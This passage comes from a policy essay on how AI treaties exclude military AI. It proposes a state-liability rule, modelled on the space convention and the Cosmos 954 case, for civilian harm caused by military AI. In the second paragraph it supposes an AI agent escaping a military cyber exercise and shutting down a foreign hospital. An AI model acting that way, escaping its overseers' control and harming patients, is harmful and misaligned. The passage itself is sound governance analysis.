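Almost all of these initiatives leave out military AI. Article 3 of the World AI Cooperation Organization's agreement limits it to civilian uses. The Council of Europe convention excludes national defence and lets states exempt activities that protect national security. Draft terms for the UN's scientific panel on AI and its global dialogue confined both to the non-military domain (UN, 2025). Separate UN talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014, but Yao and colleagues note that the talks have produced nothing binding, partly because a few countries can block a consensus.

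This is a large gap, because the same model can serve both civilian and military purposes. Yao and colleagues report that the US Defense Department combined Anthropic's Claude with a military data platform in 2025. If an agent escaped from a military cyber exercise and shut down a foreign hospital, the patients would be in as much danger as in a civilian accident, but their families would probably find that the treaties on AI did not apply, the logs were secret and the foreign state was immune from suit.

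Governments are unlikely to let foreign judges inspect their weapons, so a treaty requiring this would probably fail. But they have accepted liability for military accidents before. The space convention has no military exception, and Cosmos 954 was a naval surveillance satellite. Canada could claim compensation without learning how the satellite worked or what it had been watching, because liability under the convention depended only on who had launched it and what damage it had done. A similar rule for AI could make a state pay for serious civilian harm caused by military AI agents that escape its control, without requiring it to reveal the model, provided that investigators could establish whose agents they were.
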